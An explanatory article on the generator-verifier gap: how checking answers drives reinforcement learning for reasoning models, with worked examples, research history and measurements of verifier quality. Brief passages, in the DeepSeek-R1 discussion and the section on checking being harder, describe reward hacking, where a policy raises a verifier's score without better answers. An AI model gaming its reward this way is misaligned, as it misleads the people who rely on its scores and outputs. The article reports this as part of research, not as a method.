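# The generator-verifier gap in reinforcement learning: how checking answers drives self-improvement, and what it costs when correct answers are rare

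## What the generator, the verifier and the improvement loop are

The generator-verifier gap is the fact that, on many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A sudoku that takes half an hour to solve may take only a minute to check. Researchers care about the gap because it lets them improve a language model without needing people who can write better answers than the model does. The model attempts a problem many times, a verifier checks the attempts, training makes the successful ones more likely, and the process repeats. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer, were trained with this general kind of reinforcement learning.

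The generator is the model that produces answers, and the verifier judges them. The verifier can be an answer key, a suite of tests for a computer program, software that checks mathematical proofs, a second trained model, or the generator itself given a different prompt. A noisy verifier sometimes passes wrong answers or rejects right ones, and an exact verifier never does.

### Attempts, scores and hit rates

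A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, and continues. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a fixed question the model amounts to a probability distribution over answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the model this way in its mathematical account of self-improvement. A weak model asked for 17 × 24 might give the correct answer, 408, a quarter of the time, 398 somewhat more often, and other numbers the rest of the time. If the model always took the most likely token, every attempt would be identical and a verifier would have nothing to choose between.

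A few terms follow from this picture:

- A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including the working before the answer. "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408" is a rollout.
- An *outcome reward* is a single score for a whole rollout, which arrives at its end. Here it is 1 for a final answer of 408 and 0 for anything else.
- The *hit rate*, written $p$, is the probability that one rollout on a given problem is correct. In the example $p = 0.25$. Papers also call it the pass rate or the success probability.
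- *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. For independent rollouts on one problem it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so four attempts at 17 × 24 give $1-0.75^4$, or about 0.68.

When $k = 1$, the last quantity is the hit rate, and a benchmark's pass@1 score is the average hit rate over its problems.

Outcome rewards are very different from the feedback a model gets in pretraining, when it learns from a huge body of existing text. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token, and training raises the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), writes the quantity to minimise as $-\log p_\theta(s)$ for a text $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Since $p_\theta(s)$ is a product of one probability per token, its logarithm is a sum with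 one term per token, so a worked solution of 500 tokens supplies 500 targets.

In reinforcement learning, the model (now usually called the policy) writes the text itself and is trained to raise its average reward. A 500-token rollout with an outcome reward gets one number. A reward of 0 doesn't show whether the mistake was in the twelfth token or the four-hundredth, or whether most of the working was sound. But training needs only a way to score the result, so nobody has to write a worked solution.

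### One turn of the loop

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for the earlier problem, 17 × 24, with a hit rate of 0.25. Two reach the correct answer of 408, one by adding 340 and 68 and the other by computing 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracting 17. Three miscalculate 17 × 4 as 58, add it to 340 and get 398. The other three get 418, 384 and 308.

The verifier compares each final answer with the key and gives two of the eight rollouts a 1 and the other six a 0. The simplest method discards the six failures and trains the model to predict the two successes token by token, as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning methods can instead keep all eight and make the rollouts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

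Ideally, the model would end up producing only its own correct rollouts. Each of those would become four times as likely as before, and the hit rate on this problem would rise to 1. Real training moves part of the way. If the hit rate rises to 0.4, about three of the next eight rollouts will be correct, so the model will have more to learn from in the next round. The loop runs over thousands of problems at once, in the hope that the methods behind the successful rollouts, such as splitting a product into parts or carrying carefully, also raise the hit rate on problems outside the training set.

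Even in this small example, two things can go wrong. A rollout that computes 17 × 20 as 350 and 17 × 4 as 58 still arrives at 408 because the errors cancel, so it would pass a check against the answer key. If the problem were so hard that all eight rollouts failed, the model would have no correct rollout to copy and no difference in scores to learn from.

### From board games to reasoning models

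Researchers developed the loop in game-playing programs. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called their version expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A neural network, the apprentice, proposes moves without looking ahead. A tree search, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations, using the apprentice's proposals to decide where to look. The apprentice then learns to imitate the expert's choices, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Search with a trained network won 97% of games against plain search, while plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the same opponent. The final program, which started with no knowledge of strategy, beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion among Hex programs.

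AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, applied the same idea on a much larger scale and learned without human games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from human games and relied heavily on search during play. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in the 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds a move and played noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move immediately. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, credits such programs with reasoning beyond the human level, at least in the narrow domain of combinatorial board games. The rules of these games determine who has won. Most questions people ask a language model have no such rules, and researchers who applied the loop to language began with questions that had an answer key.

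Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) cite expert iteration as the inspiration for *STaR*. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few examples of step-by-step working, had it attempt a large set of problems, and kept the working that led to correct answers. They then trained the original model on that working and used the newly trained model for the next round. In a test of adding two numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J's accuracy was initially below 1% for two-digit numbers and near zero for longer ones. After 16 rounds it reached 89.5% overall, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without working.

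Zelikman and colleagues also ran into the loop's main weakness: the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Without help, the model stayed poor at $n$-digit sums until it was good at $(n-1)$-digit ones. They therefore revealed the correct answer on failed problems, asked the model for working that led to it, and trained on that working as if no hint had been given. This raised two-digit accuracy from under 1% to 32% in one round. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving through the loop even on arithmetic.

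Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested a simpler version, ReST-EM, on larger models and harder problems. They had Google's PaLM 2 models write 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. They kept the solutions that matched an answer key or passed a set of test cases, and trained the base model on at most ten of these per problem. Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by about six percentage points. More surprisingly, in a matched comparison on roughly 5,000 questions with one solution each, training on the model's own correct solutions worked better than training on human-written ones. In programming, most of the gains came in the first round, and a second round made test results worse, probably because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

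These improvements were modest, and it wasn't obvious that the loop would become a central way of training models until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed little beyond saying that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, the working it writes before answering. *o1 a technical primer* set out four guesses at the method. The simplest, "guess and check", was to sample attempts, filter them with a verifier and train on those that passed. The primer described this as probably too computationally inefficient, and reported that Sasha Rush, one of the researchers whose analysis it drew on, thought a method that scored intermediate steps was more likely.

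*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the first detailed public recipe. It describes R1-Zero, a model trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct (or the program passed its tests) and whether the output followed a set format, with no score for intermediate steps. Over 10,400 steps, average pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rollouts grew longer, and the model began to go back over its own steps without being shown how. These results don't show what OpenAI did, but they do establish that outcome rewards can be enough, given a strong starting model.

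DeepSeek avoided using trained reward models on the reasoning problems because, in its experience, large-scale training leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that raise the verifier's score without being better. When training the full R1 model, DeepSeek did use them for qualities such as helpfulness, which have no answer key, but only in the last 400 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage.

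R1's approach is now standard in the field and is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Liu and colleagues describe it as a complement to training on human preferences, since a checker for mathematics or code can't judge tone or safety. Reinforcement learning is also extending to tasks that are harder to check. An OpenAI team later reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require written proofs. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof-checking tools.

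### Where the phrase comes from

The generator-verifier gap was earlier called the "generator-discriminator gap", a term that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) credit to Alex Gray in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. To test whether a model can tell when its own answers are poor, they had it pick the better of two and compared its pick with an average answer. The pick was consistently better, except on tasks the model could not do at all. They also warned that evaluation is not always easier than generation, since assessing a proposal for dealing with climate change may take as much economics as writing one.

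Brown gave the phrase its present form in the Sequoia Capital interview, while trying to explain what reasoning is. He described "a generator verifier gap" on problems where a correct solution is hard to produce but much easier to recognise. He placed problems on a spectrum, with Sudoku at one end and naming the capital of Bhutan, which he took to be as hard to verify as to answer, at the other. Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" for the same idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

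A few months after o1's release, Song and colleagues measured the gap as the rise in average answer quality after filtering or reweighting a model's answers by a verifier's scores. Their measure describes a particular pair of generator and verifier, whereas Brown was describing problems, so the two gaps can differ. School mathematics is a standard example of work that is easier to check than to do, but Song and colleagues found that small models judging their own solutions to it usually had a measured gap of zero or less.

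However, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports that models taught invented facts could reliably confirm a fact before they could produce it. This suggests that a half-trained model might fail to name Bhutan's capital but still confirm that it is Thimphu, so Brown's example fits a person with no reference book better than it fits such a model. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, as in sudoku, and aesthetic ones, as in recognising good prose one could not have written.

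### What the loop depends on

Improvement depends on whether the check carries usable information. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, an early post on the subject, harsimony (2022) argued that the filter limits how far a model can improve, because improvement stops once every story the model writes looks equally good to the judge. The commenter gwern replied that a better question is where new information comes from. A Go program can keep generating it by playing out the rules, but a model can't work out the gender of a French noun it has never seen just by reflecting. Voting among a model's own answers can bring out ability it already has, but gwern expected that to work only about once.

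harsimony also noted that the model must produce good outputs often enough for the filter to find them. At a hit rate of $p$, one success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, which is four for the multiplication above and 10,000 for a problem with a hit rate of one in 10,000. At that second rate, only about one in 625 groups of 16 rollouts, the size DeepSeek used, would contain a correct answer.

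## Why checking an answer can be easier than producing one, and when it is not

When only one in 10,000 answers is correct, a training loop has to check thousands of wrong answers for every right one it finds. This is practical only if each check takes little work and the results are mostly correct, which might be true for three different reasons. Solving the problem may require a long search that checking does not. The rule for judging answers may be simpler than the skill of producing them, so a model can learn it from less data. Or someone may have already worked out the answer or written tests for it.

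### Search

Checking a finished sudoku means confirming that the given digits are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains 1 to 9. The work is the same however hard the puzzle was. Solving the puzzle means trying digits, following the consequences and backing out of dead ends. Similarly, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error by hand, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right.

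*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models where no exact check exists, points out that anyone with a checker can solve the problem slowly by proposing candidates and testing each one. The gap therefore lies in how much compute the search takes. If a candidate takes $g$ units of compute to write and $c$ to check, and is correct with probability $p$, then finding a correct one takes $(g+c)/p$ units on average. For random digits in the 50 empty cells of a sudoku with one solution, $p = 9^{-50}$, or about one in $5 \times 10^{47}$. Faster checking can't make up for such a small $p$, but a generator that proposes better candidates can raise it.

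The P versus NP question is whether an algorithm can always avoid such a search. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all the groups.

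Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-recognised warm-up for P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that Aaronson feels a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far", while Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime.

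Whether P equals NP has limited bearing on training language models. P ≠ NP would mean that, for some problems in NP, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. This concerns the worst cases and how running time grows with problem size. Fortnow notes that P = NP could be true with an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that neural networks can work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

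P ≠ NP also wouldn't settle which everyday problems are hard. Factoring could still have a fast algorithm, since its difficulty is an assumption based on many failed attempts to find one. Such assumptions sometimes fail. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the schemes.

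A particular model faces problems of a fixed size, and it can have trouble with very easy ones. GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers at first, although addition is far easier than the hard problems in NP. A language model checking a sudoku may also misread a column, even though a ten-line program would check the grid perfectly. So complexity theory explains why a gap might exist, but anyone running a training loop still has to measure how often their generator succeeds and how often their verifier errs.

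Web search is a more practical example. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, often because they must satisfy several obscure conditions. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one, and that this difference grew as the tasks got harder. Once the model has a candidate, it can look up that person or event and check whether the conditions hold.

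The evidence from open-ended mathematics that checking is easier is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to very hard problems. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But a verifier that approved every step would agree with the human annotators exactly as often as the generator was right, so beating that share is a low bar.

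### A simpler thing to learn

The second reason is that learning to check an answer can take less data than learning to produce one. For example, suppose a model learns about a maze from examples of good and bad routes. To judge a route, the model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall. To walk the maze, it has to learn the right direction at every cell, which takes many more examples.

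The maze comes from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), an attempt to explain a puzzle about training on human preferences. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. Offline methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjust the policy directly on those pairs. Online methods first use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer. The policy then writes new answers, and training pushes it towards the ones that score well.

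Online methods usually work better than offline ones, which is odd because the reward model was trained on the same preference pairs and can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs do. The policy's new answers add no human judgements either.

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same place. A reward model $r$ is usually fitted by assuming that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

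$$\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Now, a policy $\pi$ gives each answer a probability $\pi(y)$, and the logarithm of that probability can itself serve as a reward. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the functions of the form $\log \pi(y)$. Then looking for the reward model that best fits the data is the same problem as looking for the policy that best fits it, and the two solutions satisfy $\hat r(y) = \log \hat\pi(y)$.

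The online method still has its reinforcement learning stage to go. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. For a reward $r$, the best such policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Putting in the fitted reward gives

$$e^{\hat r(y)} = e^{\log \hat\pi(y)} = \hat\pi(y),$$

which is the policy that the offline method would have found directly. This holds for any amount of data, provided that both methods optimise perfectly. With an extra assumption, that the policy class contains the best policies, the result also covers the usual case in which training penalises the policy for drifting too far from its starting point.

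In practice, online training did better than offline training when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise text. They gave both methods the same starting model, preference data, optimiser and settings, and built the reward model from the same network with one extra layer. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policies had win rates roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of preference data. A round of online training even improved a policy that had already been trained offline on the same pairs.

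They then tested possible explanations. Extra training steps did not explain the gap, which remained when both methods took the same number of steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. The gap also remained when all the preference data came from a single model.

The remaining explanation is that good summaries are easier to judge than to write. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when the same network could represent both. If the reward is simple, the reward model can learn it from the available pairs, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked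 the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging becomes as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

- They cut the summaries to two words, less than a tenth of the previous maximum length, so that there was little left to plan. Online training then improved the win rate by only about 1%.
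- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference. To judge by this measure, a model must in effect know the reference summary, and a model that knows it could simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its ceiling.

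These are good tests, but there are only two, both on summarisation with small models. Cutting a summary to two words also leaves fewer differences for any reward model to detect, which might shrink the advantage by itself. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against its rivals.

A similar account may fit factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues suggest that recognising a fact is easier to learn than stating it because recognition usually requires only a yes or no, while stating the fact means choosing each token from the whole vocabulary. They found that the gap usually closes once the model has seen the fact often enough. Swamy and colleagues likewise expect the online advantage to disappear with unlimited preference data, though their experiments were far from that point.

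The puzzle about information doesn't arise with an answer key or a proof checker, since each verdict on a new rollout can add information.

### Answers and tests made in advance

Multiplication takes about as long to check as to do, but 17 × 24 was easy to check because the verifier already had the answer. Wei calls this kind of preparation front-loading. With an answer key, a competition problem that takes an hour to solve takes almost no time to check, and with good test cases, nobody has to read a program line by line to check it. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the request is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones would settle many answers but not all.

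Someone still has to solve the problem or write the tests, but they do it once, and a training run can use the result thousands of times. If a run checks 10,000 rollouts with tests that took an hour to write, that hour comes to about a third of a second per rollout. But an answer key exists only for questions that someone has already answered, and tests catch only the failures their author thought of.

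Proof checkers avoid the first of these limits. Lean, the most widely used in recent AI work, checks each step of a proof written in its formal language and doesn't need a known solution for comparison. It does need a formal statement of the theorem. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch warns that if somebody translates the theorem into Lean incorrectly, Lean may verify a different theorem from the one intended. So the statement is also information that has to be prepared in advance, and a loop that trains on thousands of formal problems relies on all of their translations being correct.

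The same proof can be easy for one checker and very hard for another. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, with a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A training loop only needs to know whether Lean accepts the proof, but a mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true has much more work to do.

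### Wei's verifier's law

Wei turns the gap into a prediction, the verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. More specifically, Wei says that trainability depends on five conditions:

1. *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. *Fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
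3. *Scalable to verify*: many checks can run at once.
4. *Low noise*: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Objective truth and low noise concern whether the check is right, while speed and scale concern how quickly answers can be checked and how many can be checked at once. These four properties of checking matter for learning because, as Wei argues, a network learns most when it can take many training steps with a lot of signal in each. Continuous reward concerns only learning. A sudoku checker that returns just "right" or "wrong" is already as accurate as a checker can be, so finer grades would help only by distinguishing near misses from hopeless attempts during training.

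*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when judges disagree, no verifier that always returns the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate, because any verdict will contradict at least one judge. This disagreement limits the verifier's accuracy but need not prevent training, since training on human preferences works with an imperfect verifier.

The law leaves out the hit rate. Guessing a random 20-digit password meets the first four conditions perfectly: everyone agrees on what counts as correct, a check takes a fraction of a second, many checks can run in parallel, and the verdict is never wrong. But only one guess in $10^{20}$ succeeds, so the loop would never produce a success. If the checker instead returned the number of correct digits, anyone could find the password by changing one digit at a time, in at most 180 changes. A continuous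 reward can therefore make up for a very low hit rate.

Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks lack a graded reward, and suggests averaging right-or-wrong scores over many examples. This gives a model a graded score, but it doesn't rank two failed attempts at the same problem. If every rollout fails, the average is zero. Wei's law also describes tasks, but the hit rate depends on the model too. One model might solve a problem once in four attempts and another once in a million. The problem is "possible to solve" for both, and the answer key is the same, but only the first model can easily learn from it.

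The evidence for the law is suggestive at best. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far, but also that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. A better example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and improves the ones that score well. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Any proposed arrangement is quick to check, and arrangements can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon, so the problem meets all five conditions. However, OpenAI's success with written olympiad proofs suggests that a task can be fairly hard to verify and still trainable.

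### When checking is as hard or harder

Checking saves little work when producing the answer doesn't require a search. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers. Without an answer key, a checker has to read every digit, which is nearly as much work as doing the sum. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, put multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) in the same category, and found that models gained less from checking there than on sudoku.

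Checking a large matrix product doesn't require redoing it. Multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and comparing the results takes much less computation. One such test misses a wrong product at most half the time, and ten independent tests miss it less than once in 1,000. But a model that redoes the multiplication gets no benefit from this shortcut, so how easy a task is to check depends partly on the method the checker uses.

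Checking is also little easier than answering when the task is to recall a fact, because confirming the answer takes nearly the same knowledge as giving it. Lu and colleagues explain the small gains they found on knowledge questions this way. Checking is easier when the fact is half-learned or the checker can look it up.

Checking an answer can also take longer than producing it. Someone can write an essay full of confident claims without researching any of them, but a fact-checker has to research them all. Wei cites Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The difference can be even larger for scientific hypotheses. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Testing a thousand diets at once would not help a training loop much, because each round could start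 only after the previous round's results were in.

*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal languages, is useful for thinking about these cases. Producing something is easy when the producer is free to choose an easy example. Anyone can produce a grammatical sentence by applying the rules at random, but a parser has to handle whatever sentence it receives. Once the sentence has to express a particular meaning, generation becomes as hard as parsing, or harder.

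That freedom causes the most trouble when the producer picks examples that will fool the checker. A programmer can hide a flaw in a single place, but a reviewer has to look everywhere to find it. Reinforcement learning can create the same situation without any intent to deceive, because it reinforces whatever passes the check, including reward hacks.

### Is verification easier in general?

Some AI alignment researchers have argued that it is circular to cite P ≠ NP as evidence that verification is generally easier than generation. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't cover problems whose solutions are hard to check. Their counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a single word halts, but no algorithm can correctly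 decide whether every possible program halts.

This example is persuasive partly because the writer has to produce only one program of their own choosing, while the checker has to handle all programs. The comparison changes if the writer must also supply a reason to believe that the program halts. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors seems to be very hard. The check becomes easy if the writer also supplies the factors.

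A second reply is that the checker doesn't have to decide every case. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one so close to six inches that only a precise instrument would show whether it qualifies. They can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a person who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for one that is easier to check. This is often enough in everyday life, which may be why it seems obvious that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one.

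A training loop can apply the same policy of rejecting answers the verifier can't check, but it may discard correct ones. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers for this reason, the loop needs twice as many attempts for each correct answer it keeps. Training will also favour solutions that are easy for the verifier to check. That may be welcome in a proof, but less so if it excludes the only methods that work on harder problems.

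Asking the checker again doesn't help if a bad answer looks clearly good to it. Sceptics add that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Those who defend the claim that checking is easier reply that finding a flaw and confirming it are separate tasks. A security hole may take weeks to find, but once somebody points it out, a working attack can prove it exists. A second model could search for flaws, and people would only have to check what it reports.

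Searching for flaws works well for rejecting bad answers. Accepting a good answer is harder, because a search that finds no flaw may have missed one. A reviewer who fixes every reported bug still doesn't know that the program is free of bugs. The two sides disagreed about how often flaws are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. One side wanted to see examples, and the other replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common.

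## Measuring the gap before training

A small experiment can show whether a particular model will gain from a particular verifier. The experimenter samples answers from the model, filters them with the verifier, and measures how much the average quality rises. Song and colleagues defined this experiment exactly, so anyone planning a training loop can test its verifier before training begins.

### The definition and a worked example

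Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that a generator $f$ produces. If answers are simply right or wrong, this is the average hit rate. A verifier $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to one, gives a reweighted generator, written $f[w(\hat u_g)]$. The measured gap is the difference in average quality:

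$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

If the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, reweighting means throwing away the rejected answers. Other weights correspond to other ways of training. For example, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model corresponds to a weight of $e^{s/\beta}$ for an answer with score $s$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

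Song and colleagues illustrate the definition with a school math problem. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and worked for 50 minutes, so the correct answer is $10. The generator writes five answers. Three reach $10, one treats 50 minutes as half an hour and gets $6, and the last makes the same mistake but adds an imaginary $2 bonus and gets $8. Accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and the $8 answer, and rejects the other two. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, or 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. Filtering improved accuracy even though the verifier misjudged two of the five answers.

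A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the babysitting example it is 6.7 out of a possible 40 points, or about 17%. Over a whole dataset, the division happens separately for each question $x$ before averaging:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right],$$

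where $J_x$ is the average quality on that question and $U_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality, which is 1 for right-or-wrong answers.

For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, some algebra shows what the gap depends on. Suppose the hit rate on a problem is $p$, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $e$. The share of accepted answers that are correct is $pt/(pt+(1-p)e)$, and subtracting $p$ gives

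$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(t-e)}{pt+(1-p)e}.$$

The gap is positive only if the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. In the example, $p = 0.6$, $t = 2/3$ and $e = 1/2$, so the gap is again 6.7 points.

Measuring the gap also lets researchers separate the verifier's contribution from other effects of training. If the trained model imitated the filtered answers perfectly, its accuracy would rise by exactly the gap. When Song and colleagues trained two mid-sized Qwen-1.5 models, accuracy rose by more than the gap in the first round because the models also learned the required answer format. Comparing only accuracy before and after training would have attributed the whole improvement to the verifier.

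Some researchers use almost the same name for a different quantity. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selection, which is the share of problems for which the generator found a correct answer but the verifier failed to pick it. A large value of this quantity means that the verifier is doing badly, whereas a large measured gap means that it is doing well.

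### What the first measurements found

Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models, which have been through pretraining but no later tuning, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are very weak by current standards, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, although the design is still a good template. For each question they drew 128 answers, had a model judge each answer and compared the filtered answers with the full set. They tried three kinds of judging:

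- In multiple choice, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it gives to "Correct" is the score.
- In reasoned judging, the model writes a justification first and then gives either a mark out of ten or a yes-or-no verdict.
- In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners go through to the next round.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions, the smallest models mostly had gaps of zero or less. The smallest Qwen-2 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did better on GSM8K, gaining 0.6 points when it judged answers with reasoning and 3.4 points when it judged them by multiple choice. But multiple choice was erratic and brought no gain for some much larger models, while judging with reasoning always helped the medium and large ones.

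Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark, using multiple-choice judging. Accuracy rose from 6.5% for the smallest model to 41.5% for the largest, but the gap stayed below one point at every size, as they had expected.

The sudoku results are more surprising. The puzzles were only 4 by 4, and the models had to reason through both solving and checking them. Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved about 2% or fewer, and their gaps were within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering its solutions by its own checks raised this to 25.8%, a gap of 17 points. So a task can be easy to check in theory and still have no measured gap if the model can't carry out the check. Song and colleagues suggest, only as an after-the-fact explanation, that the models saw plenty of checked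 mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudokus.

They also found that, with reasoned marks, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, while the absolute gap showed no such trend. A larger model could have a larger relative gap just because it solves more problems, even if it is no better at judging answers. Dividing the formula above by $1-p$ gives a relative gap of $p(t-e)/(pt+(1-p)e)$, which rises with the hit rate even if $t$ and $e$ stay the same.

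Pairing different models is a cleaner test, because the generator can stay fixed while the verifier changes. This table gives the gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K with reasoned marks:

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
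| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger models were better judges, with the gap growing with the size of the verifier in every row. Accuracy rose by more than 21 points when the largest model filtered the smallest model's answers, and fell by about three when the roles were reversed. With multiple choice, the same two pairings gave gaps of 24.9 and −4.1 points. A negative gap means the filter removed a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, so training on the remaining answers would probably have made the generator worse.

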